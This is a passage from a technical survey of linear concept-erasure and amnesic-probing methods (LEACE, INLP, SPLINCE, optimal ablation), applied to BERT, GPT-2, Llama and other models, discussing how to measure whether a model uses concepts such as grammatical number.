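A is the classifier's accuracy on this group, and A* is a clean classifier's accuracy on the same group. If the clean classifier is right 80% of the time and the edited one 60%, the score is 0.25. On the artificial sentences, where the experimenters could also change the concept in the text and observe the effect, the two measures correlated at 0.83. A researcher can compute the score before and after an edit, and can run the edit on a clean classifier as a preliminary check.

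### Measuring information with the correlation broken

Correlation affects how we measure an edit as well as how we construct it. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (Guerner, Liu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a language that has only two verb forms, "goes", which makes up 70% of the text, and "walk", which makes up 30%. Suppose one coordinate of the embedding encodes the verb and another encodes singular or plural. Deleting the second coordinate is the right way to remove grammatical number, but all 0.88 bits of information about grammatical number remain, because "go" is always singular in this language and "walk" is always plural. Removing that information completely requires deleting the verb as well.

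To avoid rewarding that deletion, they split each embedding into a concept part, which the edit deletes, and the rest, and compute information under a distribution in which the two are independent. They do this by combining the rest of one embedding with concept parts drawn at random from others. In the two-verb language, this produces embeddings for "walks" and "go", which never occur in the text. The verb then no longer predicts grammatical number, so deleting only the embedding's second coordinate counts as a complete removal.

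They also do without a probe. They take the probabilities that the language model itself assigns to words, and ask how much the embedding, or a part of it, determines whether the next word is singular or plural. Two definitions describe how well the split isolates the concept:

- **Erasure:** the rest of the embedding contains no information about the concept.
- **Encapsulation:** the concept part contains all the information about the concept.

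Two more requirements concern the other information that helps to predict the next word. Containment requires that the concept part of the representation hold none of this information, and stability requires that the rest of the representation preserve all of it. Elazar and colleagues had earlier measured how much an edit changed the model's probabilities over the whole vocabulary. That total includes the intended change, such as from "locks" to "lock". Stability excludes the intended change by comparing words that have the same value of the concept.

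Guerner and colleagues fitted LEACE to embeddings from several language models and expressed each property as a ratio whose ideal value is 1. The concepts were verb number in English, grammatical gender in French, and opinions on four aspects of restaurants in English-language reviews.

| Concept and model | Erasure | Encapsulation | Containment | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb number, GPT-2 large | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
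| Verb number, Llama-2-7B | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 1.05 |
| French gender, French GPT-2 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Average over all concepts and models | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.83 |

The single dimension that LEACE deleted held a little over half of the information about verb number, and the other dimensions still held almost a quarter. The rest appears in neither part alone and may depend on both parts coming from the same text. Collateral damage, measured by stability, was minimal, but it was greater for the restaurant reviews, where stability fell as low as 0.60.

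A containment of 0.87 or 0.78 means this dimension also held 13% or 22% of the other information about the next word. That is a lot for one dimension out of more than a thousand, and Guerner and colleagues take it as a sign that grammatical number is strongly correlated with other features of the text.

The ratios do not show why the removal was incomplete. LEACE used the original, correlated data and may have removed a tilted direction, as in the two-noun example, or the models may encode part of the concept nonlinearly. Guerner and colleagues could not distinguish between these explanations. They would have preferred to search for the deletion that scores best on their measure, but the sums it requires are too large to compute.

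### Preserving the covariance with a task

If a researcher knows which other information matters, the edit can take it into account. The method of Holstege and colleagues, SPLINCE, adds a second condition to the one that LEACE imposes on the edit P. The covariance between embedding and task label must stay exactly as it was:

PΣ(h, Z) = 0 and PΣ(h, Y) = Σ(h, Y)

Here Σ(h, Z) is the covariance of the embedding with the concept, and Σ(h, Y) is its covariance with the task. Among the edits that meet both conditions, SPLINCE selects the one with the smallest expected squared change. If the two covariances overlap completely in some direction, no edit can delete one and keep the other; otherwise, such an edit exists.

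Without the second condition, much of the covariance with the task can disappear. Holstege and colleagues removed gender from biographies while trying to preserve whether the person was a professor. They selected the biographies so that 90% of the men and 10% of the women were professors. LEACE kept 7% of the squared length of the covariance with "professor", and SAL, the orthogonal version of the same deletion, kept 0.1%. SPLINCE is designed to keep all of this covariance.

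In the two-noun example, the conditions completely determine the edit. It has to send (1, 0.6) to zero and leave (0.6, 1) unchanged. The table shows its outcome alongside those of the other edits. The average score is the mean of the second number over sentences whose nearest noun is singular.

| Edit | Length of Z's effect | Length of B's effect | Average score for B | Frozen reader of B correct |
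|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 84% |
| Mean projection | 0.51 | 0.86 | 0.47 | 69% |
| LEACE | 0.52 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 69% |
| SPLINCE | 1.09 | 1.82 | 1 | 69% |
| Mean projection, balanced labels | 0 | 1 | 1 | 84% |

SPLINCE restores the average score to its original value by stretching the one remaining dimension. This nearly doubles B's effect, makes Z's effect larger than it was originally, and amplifies the noise in proportion, so the frozen reader is no more accurate. Preserving a concept's covariance is therefore different from preserving its effect. In a larger embedding, restoring a score can still help a frozen model that adds it to other scores, because the score regains its usual weight in the sum.

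The experiments show both the benefit and the stretching. In one, Holstege and colleagues gave three Llama models prompts such as "the plumber wanted that" and compared the probabilities of "he" and "she" as the next word. Each profession had a stereotype score, high for plumbers and low for nurses, and a factual gender score, high for "waiter" and low for "waitress". They removed the stereotype in the last layer and tried to preserve factual gender. A one-point rise in the stereotype score originally multiplied the odds of "he" by 3.6 to 4.0. After each of the three edits, it multiplied them by 0.8 to 0.9. The next table gives the corresponding factors for the factual gender score.

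| Model | No edit | SAL | LEACE | SPLINCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 15.7 | 5.9 | 12.1 | 24.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 20.2 | 4.8 | 16.3 | 33.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 19.0 | 3.5 | 7.7 | 13.4 |

The factor was always highest with SPLINCE. But LEACE came closer to leaving the model's use of factual gender unchanged in both Llama 2 models, where SPLINCE raised the factor by more than half. When Holstege and colleagues edited the last nine layers of the smaller Llama 2 model, SPLINCE raised it from 15.7 to 78.2. This may be welcome if the goal is to make a model rely on facts instead of stereotypes. In a causal experiment, it is collateral damage because the edit has strengthened a concept it should have left alone.

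In the biographies of professors, SPLINCE's advantage over the other edits in preserving accuracy grew as gender and profession became more strongly linked. With all 28 professions, where the link is weaker, a frozen classifier's accuracy was 81.3% before editing, 81.1% after either SPLINCE or LEACE, and 78.4% after SAL. On a test of which person a pronoun refers to, SPLINCE did best in two of the three Llama models, but its accuracy declined as the edit covered more layers. Holstege and colleagues acknowledge that the method sometimes fails in middle layers, and that protecting the task's covariance can require large changes to the embeddings.

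The proof about projections that collapse the same directions also implies that SPLINCE can improve on LEACE and SAL only when the classifier is frozen or retrained with a penalty on its weights.

Pont and Garth propose a different remedy for cases where the classifier can be retrained. They first train a transformation of the embeddings that reduces the overlap between the concept and the task, then apply an existing eraser. On average, this raised accuracy in the worst-served group by 21.89 points, with similar leakage of the concept. The added transformation is a drawback for causal analysis because, even before the removal, it changes the embeddings that the frozen model receives.

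### Holding the scores of other concepts fixed

SPLINCE protects a covariance, which is an average over a dataset. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, instead protect scores in each individual embedding. Their method requires a list of concepts, each with its own vector. They obtain these vectors without labelled images, by passing captions that mention the concept through CLIP, a model that embeds text and images in the same space. An embedding's score for a concept is its dot product with that concept's vector. The edit sets the score of the erased concept to zero, keeps the scores of all the others, and otherwise changes the embedding as little as possible:

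ĥ = h − CG⁺(Cᵀh − t)

The columns of C are the concept vectors, so Cᵀh is the list of current scores. The list t contains the desired scores, which are zero for the erased concept and unchanged for the rest. G⁺ is the pseudoinverse of CᵀC and corrects for the overlap between concept vectors. The part of the embedding at right angles to all the concept vectors stays the same.

Suppose the vector for "harbour" is (1, 0), the vector for "bay" is (0.6, 0.8), and an image has the embedding (2, 1). The image scores 2 for both concepts. Deleting the "harbour" direction gives (0, 1) and lowers the score for "bay" to 0.8. The edit of Canizales and colleagues instead gives (0, 2.5), which scores 0 for "harbour" and still scores 2 for "bay". As with SPLINCE, protecting an overlapping concept requires stretching what is left. However, the cosine of the angle between the embedding and the concept vector,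 another common measure of a concept's strength, falls from 0.89 to 0.80 for "bay".

The edit controls only the scores for the vectors on the list. It does not guarantee linear guardedness, because a new probe may still detect harbours along a different direction from the one derived from the captions. The list had between 150 and 300 entries in the experiments, and concepts missing from it are protected only by the preference for a small change. If two concepts have the same vector, no edit can set one score to zero and keep the other, and the formula halves both.

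## Testing whether a model uses the concept

Suppose an edit has removed grammatical number from the embedding at the gap in "the boy with the keys [MASK] the door", and has passed the checks for leftover traces of number and damage to other information. The researcher can then run the rest of BERT and see whether it still gives "locks" a higher probability than "lock". Elazar and colleagues built a procedure called amnesic probing around this step, and most later experiments follow it.

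### The procedure and its two controls

1. Train a linear probe for the concept on embeddings from the chosen layer. If it does no better than a constant guess, stop, because there is nothing to remove.
2. Remove the concept, and check that a new probe falls to the level of a constant guess.
3. Pass the edited embeddings through the rest of the frozen model. Record how often it predicts the right word and how far its probabilities over the whole vocabulary have moved.
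4. Delete the same number of random directions from the original embeddings and repeat step 3.
5. Attach the correct label to each edited embedding, retrain the model's final step and measure accuracy again.

The usual measure of movement in step 3 is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the edit leaves every probability unchanged. It can detect shifts too small to change the model's top choice.

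Step 4 controls for lost dimensions, so the targeted edit has to lower accuracy more than the random edit does. Step 5 controls for collateral damage. Each value of the concept gets its own vector of 32 numbers, which is trained together with the new final step.

Step 5 can be too lenient, because the label may add information that the model never had. When a mask hides a word, BERT has to infer its part of speech from context. In that setting, attaching the correct part of speech after the removal raised accuracy to 66.49%, above the original 56.98%. A gain this large could conceal some collateral damage.

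### What BERT loses with each property

Elazar and colleagues ran the procedure on BERT's final layer in two settings. In the first, the input contains the word that BERT has to predict, so the task is mostly to copy it, and BERT is right about 94% of the time. The table shows BERT's accuracy in this setting.

| Property removed | Directions deleted | Probe accuracy before | Word accuracy after removal | After random deletions | After restoring labels |
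|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% | 73.8% |
| Fine parts of speech | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% | 92.7% |
| Coarse parts of speech | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% | 97.3% |
| Named entities | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% | 96.1% |
| Phrase starts | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% | 97.0% |
| Phrase ends | 22 | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% | 96.9% |

By the rule in step 4, BERT's final step uses the first four properties but not phrase boundaries. The dependency result is the least secure, because the random deletions did almost as much damage and the labels recovered only part of the loss.

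In the second setting, a mask hid the word, as in BERT's training. Phrase boundaries now made a small difference. Removing phrase ends lowered accuracy from 57.71% to 56.19%, while random deletions lowered it to 57.27%.

Across the six properties, probe accuracy was almost uncorrelated with the effect of removal (rank correlation about 0.09, p = 0.87). People often cite this finding as a reason to distrust probes, but six properties are too few to show that the two are unrelated, since a rank correlation would have to reach almost 0.9 to be statistically significant. The model's accuracy also fell more for every property that had more directions deleted, with dependency labels highest on both measures and phrase ends lowest. The phrase boundaries are better evidence that probe accuracy can fail to predict the effect of removal.

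BERT's errors are further evidence that it uses parts of speech to predict hidden words. Removing coarse part-of-speech information reduced its accuracy on conjunctions from 78% to 4% and on determiners, such as "the", from 82% to 17%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. Of 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, BERT replaced 200 with a noun or verb before the edit and 3,982 afterwards. General damage would not obviously produce this pattern, but losing information about which kind of word belongs in the gap might well lead a model to replace "and" with "rotate", as BERT did.

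### How much of the damage came from INLP

The large drops in the table came from INLP. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues argue that its later projections become increasingly random because the classifiers have less of the concept left to find. To measure the effect, they repeated the experiment for three of the six properties with INLP, mean projection and LEACE. The next table gives BERT's accuracy when the input contains the word, with the result of the matching random deletions in brackets.

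| Edit | Dependency labels | Fine parts of speech | Coarse parts of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.1% | 94.1% | 94.1% |
| INLP, original experiment | 7.1% (12.3%) | 12.3% (56.5%) | 61.9% (89.7%) |
| INLP, repeated | 8.7% (4.7%) | 14.6% (4.9%) | 73.0% (90.2%) |
| Mean projection | 79.5% (94.0%) | 65.4% (93.9%) | 86.9% (94.1%) |
| LEACE | 86.8% (93.7%) | 71.0% (94.0%) | 90.2% (94.0%) |

INLP fails the random control for dependency labels and fine parts of speech, but the control was not valid for either. For dependency labels, the control deleted 779 random directions, which is more than the embedding has dimensions, so its 4.7% is BERT's score with the whole embedding deleted. INLP's 779 directions partly overlapped, so deleting them lowered the rank of the data by only 629 and left part of the embedding for BERT to use.

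A milder version of this problem affects the original experiment. Deleting k random directions from d dimensions removes, on average, a fraction k/d of the squared length along any given direction. For fine parts of speech, the control deleted 585 of 768 dimensions, so it also removed about three quarters of the squared length along the directions that encode the concept.

Mean projection and LEACE deleted at most 45 directions, which makes the comparison with random deletions more informative. Both edits lowered accuracy more than random deletions did for all three properties. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues restored the labels, accuracy rose to nearly 97% in every case. After INLP, accuracy with the labels restored reached only 87% for dependency labels and 92% for fine parts of speech.

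The estimated size of the effects changes most. BERT loses 7 or 15 points without dependency labels, depending on the eraser, instead of 87. Fine-grained part of speech now has the largest effect of the three properties. The repeated experiment with INLP did not reproduce the earlier finding that BERT uses fine-grained part of speech, but the two more precise edits support it.

One objection is that a random deletion of the same rank is a much smaller edit. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues report the average cosine similarity between original and edited embeddings, which for an orthogonal projection is the fraction of the length that remains. For dependency labels, it was 0.83 after mean projection and 0.97 after the matching random deletions, so mean projection removed roughly 31% of the squared length and the control removed about 6%.

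Their results happen to include a control of about the right size. When they deleted 240 random directions to match INLP on coarse parts of speech, the cosine was also 0.83, and accuracy fell to 90.2%. Mean projection for dependency labels, an edit of the same size, lowered accuracy to 79.5%. The distance the embeddings moved therefore doesn't fully explain the effect, although the comparison with 94.0% exaggerates the effect.

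The paper reports one run of each experiment and says that repeated runs gave similar results. It leaves out named entities and phrase boundaries because the original data were unavailable, and adds that INLP had given no clear results for them. This is true of phrase boundaries, but removing named-entity information lowered performance by 11 points, compared with less than 2 for random deletions. It is still unknown whether a more precise edit would have a similar effect.

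### Which token and which layer

An edit in the middle of the network may not last, because attention can copy grammatical number from "boy" back into the gap. If a researcher removes number from the gap at layer 4 and the output stays the same, this shows only that the model did not depend on the gap's embedding at that layer.

Elazar and colleagues observed such recovery. They removed coarse parts of speech at one layer and trained new probes on the layers above, with the word visible in the input. The later probes lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy after removal at any of the first seven layers, but 17 to 46 points after removal at higher layers. When the word was masked, the later probes reached only 33% to 42% accuracy after removal at layer 2, close to the 32% achieved by a constant guess. Recovery therefore depends on what else the input provides.

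The choice of eraser can also change which layer seems to matter. In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from one layer of BERT at a time. Erasing it with LEACE had little effect up to layer 8 and the largest effect at layer 11, while erasing it with INLP had the largest effect at layer 6. Elazar and colleagues had also used INLP but found the largest effect at layer 11, perhaps because they subtracted the effect of random deletions at each layer.

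In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) used such edits to test where BERT uses number. They had BERT choose verb forms in Wikipedia sentences and used INLP to remove number from either the subject or the masked verb, one layer at a time. Performance fell when they removed number from the subject at layers up to 8, or from the masked verb from about layer 9 onward, but not at other layers. In the running example, BERT would need number at "boy" in the lower layers and at the gap in the last few.

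Lasri and colleagues blocked attention to find how information travels between the two positions. Stopping the masked verb from attending to the subject lowered accuracy by at most about 10 points, even over several layers. Stopping every token from attending to the subject lowered it by up to 40 points, with the largest effect when they blocked layers 2 to 8. Most of the information therefore reached the verb through other tokens. Editing "boy" at layer 6 may be too late, because "with" or "the" could already hold a copy of the information.

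The eraser also has to be fitted at the position where it is applied. Lasri and colleagues fitted one eraser on nouns and another on masked verbs. Each lowered accuracy at its own position but did almost nothing at the other. Even an eraser fitted on nouns and verbs together had little effect at the masked verb. BERT thus encodes grammatical number along different directions for nouns and verbs. A researcher who applied an eraser fitted on nouns to the masked verb could wrongly conclude that BERT ignores number.

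These swapped erasers are also a useful control. If an eraser for number has no effect at the wrong position, it is probably not doing much general damage there. Swapped erasers are a stricter control than random directions because they come from the same procedure and the same concept.

### Erasing at every layer

Concept scrubbing erases the concept from every token at each layer in turn to try to stop it from re-entering. If a layer reconstructs the concept in a linear form, the next eraser removes it. Belrose and colleagues say that INLP could not be used this way because its damage would accumulate until the model produced gibberish.

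They scrubbed part-of-speech information from seven models that generate text one token at a time, three from Meta's LLaMA family and four from EleutherAI's Pythia family. The part-of-speech labels came from a tagging program. The table gives each model's prediction error in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. SAL is the orthogonal counterpart of LEACE, and the last column gives the error of a predictor that uses only token frequencies.

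| Model | No edit | Random deletions | LEACE | SAL | Token frequency only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
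| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Scrubbing part-of-speech information with LEACE at least doubled the error of every model, while random deletions had almost no effect. Belrose and colleagues take this as strong evidence that language models rely heavily on linearly encoded parts of speech. Scrubbing with SAL raised the error further, which they attribute to collateral damage. They note that they would have overestimated the importance of parts of speech if they had used only SAL.

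The last column suggests that LEACE may also overestimate how much a model relies on the concept. After scrubbing, three of the Pythia models predicted text worse than a baseline that uses only token frequencies. A model that had lost only parts of speech should still be able to fall back on which tokens are common. The edited embeddings must therefore also disrupt the frozen layers in some other way, so the increase in error reflects both that disruption and the loss of the concept. Belrose and colleagues say the method still needs to be validated on narrower concepts by testing whether behaviour changes as expected.

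### Tests with a known answer

For most concepts, nobody knows in advance whether the model uses them, so a surprising result could be a discovery or a failure of the method. In *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions*, Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues (2023) chose a task for which they had clear expectations. The model has to decide whether one sentence implies another that differs in a single noun phrase. "Lara owns a poodle" implies "Lara owns a dog", but negation reverses the direction of the implication. The answer depends on two features: whether the new phrase is more general, more specific or unrelated, and whether the context preserves or reverses the implication.

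Rozanova and colleagues used INLP on the embedding that the final classifier reads in five BERT and RoBERTa models. One RoBERTa model was 79.8% accurate. Removing the relation between the phrases changed its accuracy by 0.06 points, removing the type of context changed it by 0.09, and removing both changed it by 0.32. They then removed the correct answer itself. The accuracy of linear probes for the answer fell from 78% to about 41%, but the model's accuracy fell by only 1.6 points. A second RoBERTa model's accuracy fell by 16.5 points in the same test, so the method did not fail on every model.

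They suspect that INLP removed too little. Each feature has only two or three values, so INLP deleted few directions from a large embedding that may encode the same information several times. The random control cannot test this, because deleting a few random directions has no effect either.

The final classifier may instead use a nonlinear trace. Rozanova and colleagues discount this because they take the classifier to be linear. But a linear classifier that is still 78% accurate would be a successful linear probe, which is hard to reconcile with new probes scoring 41%. The standard RoBERTa classifier does contain a nonlinear layer, which could explain the difference.

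Their alternative, mnestic probing, keeps the directions that INLP finds and deletes everything else. In the two-number example from the start, the embedding was (2, 1) and the probe's direction was (0.6, 0.8). The amnesic edit leaves (0.8, −0.6), and the mnestic edit leaves (1.2, 1.6). The amnesic edit tests whether the model needs the concept's directions, while the mnestic edit tests whether the model can work with only those directions.

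As Rozanova and colleagues added directions back one round at a time, accuracy rose quickly for the relation between the phrases, for the combination of both features and for the answer itself. For the type of context, it rose little faster than with random directions. These results fit their expectations better than the amnesic results did, but interpreting them requires many random comparisons, because accuracy tends to rise whenever an edit keeps more of the embedding. Just three random directions sometimes matched the original model's accuracy by chance. The directions can also carry information correlated with the concept, so even a steep rise does not isolate the concept's effect.

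Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, trained small models on arithmetic tasks whose intermediate steps they could write down. One model learned two tasks that both required the remainder of a number a after division by 29. The first task also required the remainder of b after division by 31, and the second the remainder of c after division by 23. If the model computes these remainders separately, removing the step for b should make the model fail the first task but have little effect on the second.

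Amnesic probing with LEACE did not reveal this separation, but Lepori and colleagues found it with their own method, which searches for the weights that compute a variable and switches them off. In a simpler model trained to compute a² − b², amnesic probing weakly supported the right account of the intermediate steps. The comparison comes from the developers of a competing method and used tiny networks, but it shows that amnesic probing can miss structure even when the erasure is precise.

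### Removal in recent chat models

Most recent work on larger models combines removal with steering, which adds a direction to the embeddings to push behaviour one way. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) examined whether a model's answers to risk questionnaires depend on the same internal directions as its choices in two gambling tasks. The study used Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1, OLMo 3 and Ministral 3, four open chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

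Kocielnik and colleagues derived one set of steering directions from the models' own choices in the tasks and another from written instructions to take or avoid risk. Both sets could change how much risk a model took. To test whether the first set depended on the second, they deleted the instruction directions from the choice-based steering vector before adding it, and 92% of its effect on behaviour remained. When they instead deleted those directions from the embeddings of every token at every layer, 40% remained.

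The difference between the two results shows why it matters where the directions are removed. The steering vector overlaps little with the instruction directions, but the layers that process it seem to produce components along them. Editing only the vector would not have revealed this dependence.

A clear difference from the random control can still be misleading. Kocielnik and colleagues collected twelve directions for superficial cues, such as quantities and response formats, and deleted them throughout the network while the models answered questionnaires. This eliminated the effect of steering, whereas deleting twelve random directions preserved 99% of it. Steering may work through these cues, but the deletion also shifted the models' answers when there was no steering, so it may simply have disrupted their ability to produce a rating.

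Such experiments need access to a model's embeddings, which developers of the most capable commercial models do not provide. Kocielnik and colleagues, like most researchers in this area, therefore used mid-sized open models.

### How to read each outcome

If BERT still gives "locks" the higher probability after the edit, it may not use the subject's number from that embedding. It may also have used a nonlinear encoding of number that remained after the edit, recovered number from another token, or relied on a second copy along directions that the eraser missed. If the edit was made at a late layer, BERT may have already used the concept in earlier layers. Accuracy can also miss an effect, since the probability of "locks" could fall from 95% to 60% and still be the higher of the two.

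Removing the answer itself, as Rozanova and colleagues did, shows whether the experiment could have detected an effect. If even that leaves the output unchanged, then an unchanged output after removing number is not evidence that the model ignores number. Scrubbing every layer addresses re-entry, and a nonlinear probe on the edited embeddings shows whether other traces of number remain.

If the targeted edit has no larger effect than the random control, the model might not use the concept, and the effect might come only from the loss of dimensions. But if both edits delete most of the embedding, both can reduce accuracy to its minimum, as happened for dependency labels when a mask hid the word. A large random deletion also removes much of the concept. When the edits remove very few directions, a single random draw can be unrepresentative. A more precise eraser would help address these problems,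 as would a distribution of results from many random deletions, including some that move the embeddings as far as the targeted edit does.

Researchers usually report a change larger than the control's as evidence that the model uses the concept. This result rules out the loss of an equal number of arbitrary dimensions as the explanation, but the edit may also have removed a correlated concept, moved the embeddings further than the control did, or interfered with the model's ability to produce any sensible answer. The frozen layers may also respond unpredictably to an embedding unlike any they received in training.

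Restoring the label and applying an eraser from the wrong position both narrow these possibilities. The kinds of errors a model makes can be more informative than how many it makes. If BERT loses the subject's grammatical number, it should start to confuse "locks" with "lock" but still fill the gap with a verb. It should do no worse on sentences whose verb has the same form in the singular and the plural, such as "could". If it begins to fill the gap with nouns, the edit has removed more than grammatical number.

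## Whether a nullified embedding is a valid reference

Tests of behaviour and the scoring of erasers both compare real embeddings with a hypothetical one that has no value of the concept. A test of behaviour uses this nullified embedding as a baseline, measuring the effect of grammatical number as the difference between BERT's output with the original embedding and with the nullified one. When we score an eraser, the nullified embedding is the ideal. Researchers train a validation probe on separate, unedited data and use it only to judge the edit. Completeness, which runs from 0 to 1, measures how closely this probe's output matches what it should return for an embedding without number. If we are wrong about what such an embedding looks like, we may misjudge how much BERT relies on number and give a good eraser a bad score.

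### A sentence whose subject has no number

Canby and colleagues ask which sentence a nullifying intervention corresponds to. For do(Z=plural), one can replace "boy" with "boys" and run BERT on the new sentence to get the embedding that the edit should have produced. For do(Z=0) there is no such sentence, because every English noun is either singular or plural when someone uses it. Sentences with nouns like "sheep" come closest, since "the sheep with the bells" could mean one sheep or several, but BERT may still encode the noun as singular or plural.

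Without such sentences, nobody can collect true nullified embeddings to train a validation probe or to compare with edited embeddings. The probe learns only from embeddings of real sentences, so a nullified embedding may be unlike anything in its training data, and its output may mean little. BERT's prediction head has the same problem.

Canby and colleagues use this argument to explain why INLP had a completeness of only 0.33, while AlterRep, a counterfactual edit, reached 1.00. Both methods used the same classifiers, so Canby and colleagues suspect that the problem is nullification itself rather than any particular method.

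However, BERT may still be able to use an embedding that no sentence produces. Every new sentence gives BERT an embedding it has never processed, and a point between the singular and plural embeddings might be more like the embeddings it normally processes than a point far beyond either group. Canby and colleagues also acknowledge that counterfactual edits can produce embeddings that match no specific input. Their argument therefore depends on how the scores are interpreted.

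### What a low completeness score can mean

For a concept with two values, the completeness of a nullifying edit is 1 − 2|p − 0.5|, where p is the validation probe's probability for "singular". The completeness of a counterfactual edit is the probe's probability for the intended value. The results in this part are derived from these definitions, not measured.

Suppose an edit removes grammatical number perfectly and the probe then returns the frequencies in the data, 69.8% singular and 30.2% plural. Completeness is 1 − 2 × 0.198, or 0.60.

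Canby and colleagues make the goal uniform and use the frequencies only for guarding, because a validation probe is supposed to decode what the model represents, even if the model is wrong about the sentence. If BERT encodes a singular subject as plural, the probe should return "plural", and if BERT encodes neither value, the probe should give each a probability of one half.

This is a reasonable definition of the ideal, but a real probe may not meet it. A probe trained with cross-entropy on mostly singular data normally becomes biased towards "singular", and the bias remains when the embedding is uninformative. Canby and colleagues trained their validation probes on data in which the two nouns' grammatical numbers were independent, but independence does not make singular and plural subjects equally common. Training the probe on equal numbers of each would bring its behaviour closer to the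 ideal.

The frequencies alone would not explain a score as low as 0.33, but a stronger bias could. If the probe returns 95% singular for every sentence, its output contains no information about the original subject, yet completeness is 0.1. An edit that does almost nothing can get the same score, because completeness is also 0.1 for every sentence if the probe returns 95% singular for singular subjects and 5% singular for plural ones. A researcher can tell the two cases apart by reporting the probe's average output separately for originally singular and originally plural sentences.

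A nullifying edit also has to hit a narrower range of log-odds than a counterfactual edit to get the same score. Suppose a probe's log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between its two probabilities, is 2 in favour of "plural", which corresponds to a probability of 0.88. A counterfactual edit meant to make the subject plural would score 0.88, while an edit meant to nullify number would score 0.24. To score at least 0.88, the nullifying edit has to leave the log-odds between −0.24 and 0.24, whereas the counterfactual edit can leave it at any value from 2 upwards.

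AlterRep could score far better than INLP on completeness even if both had found the right directions, because AlterRep has to push embeddings past a boundary, while INLP has to place them on it. The gap in completeness is therefore weak evidence that nullification is incoherent, even though Canby and colleagues describe their framework as unbiased between the two kinds of edit because it uses the same probes and data for both. A more basic problem remains: for a concept like number, we have no true example of a nullified embedding with which to check how a probe or a model should respond.

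### Where the edit leaves the embedding

Null-space projection sets each embedding's component along the deleted direction to zero. In the two-number example at the start, zero was halfway between the singular and plural sentences, but in real embeddings the two groups need not lie on opposite sides of zero.

Suppose that, along the deleted direction, singular subjects average 4 and plural subjects average 6. Projection moves both groups to 0, which is below both groups and closer to the singular one. The midpoint between the two averages is 5. If 69.8% of subjects are singular, the mean of all the embeddings is 4.6.

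For example, let x be the embedding's component along this direction, and suppose that BERT's frozen prediction head assigns log-odds of 10 − 2x to "locks" over "lock". A typical singular subject has x = 4, which gives "locks" a probability of 0.88, and a typical plural subject has x = 6, which gives it 0.12. If x is normally distributed with a variance of 1 in each group, the best probe trained on equal numbers of singular and plural subjects uses the same formula for the log-odds of "singular". The best probe trained at the original frequencies adds 0.84 to these log-odds. The table shows what happens when an edit moves every sentence to the same point.

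| Point where the edit leaves every embedding | Probability of "locks" | Completeness, balanced probe | Completeness, probe trained at original frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, plain projection | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 4.6, overall mean | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| 5, midpoint | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 5.4, where the second probe is undecided | 0.30 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

All four edits remove the same information, since each replaces x with a constant. Yet for a typical singular subject, the estimated effect of removing number ranges from a 12-point increase in the probability of "locks" to a 58-point decrease. The plain projection acts like do(Z=singular). Under it, the model would choose "locks" for every sentence, giving 100% accuracy on singular subjects and 0% on plural ones.

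LEACE preserves the overall mean, so in one dimension it would move every embedding to that mean, 4.6. INLP, R-LACE and mean projection, in their plain form, move embeddings to 0 unless the researcher first centres the data. If the embeddings in Canby and colleagues' experiments were similarly off-centre, that might explain some of INLP's low completeness, but the published scores aren't enough to tell.

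No constant is neutral in every sense. The midpoint treats the two values symmetrically, while the overall mean preserves the average that later parts of the network have adapted to. A probe may give equal probabilities at one point and the prediction head at another. Anyone who reports the effect of a nullifying intervention should therefore state which constant they used and check whether the effect changes with a different one.

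### Replacing a component with the least harmful constant

Researchers who switch off parts of a network face the same choice. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways that ablation, or replacing a component's value, can harm a model. Deletion removes information that the model needs. Spoofing inserts information, either by making the model treat the input as a different input or by creating a combination of signals that never occurred in training. The projection to 0 in the table does both, because it removes the subject's grammatical number and makes the model treat the subject as singular.

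They compare several replacements:

- **Zero ablation** sets the component to zero.
- **Mean ablation** uses its average over a dataset.
- **Resample ablation** uses its value from another, randomly chosen input.
- **Counterfactual ablation** uses its value from a version of the same input from which someone has removed the relevant information.
- **Optimal ablation**, their own method, uses the constant that keeps the model's predictions closest, on average, to the original ones.

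Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation all replace a component's value with one that is independent of the input, so they delete everything the component held about it. Li and Janson prove that optimal ablation causes the smallest average loss of any such method. The expected loss from a random replacement is an average of the losses from constant ones, so it can't be lower than the loss from the best constant, which optimal ablation uses. Any extra loss from another method must come from spoofing, because optimal ablation deletes just as much information.

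They measured this in GPT-2 small, an early language model, on prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". The next table gives their results for the median attention head or feed-forward block. It also gives the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original predictions in the one-number example, with every singular subject at exactly 4 and every plural one at 6.

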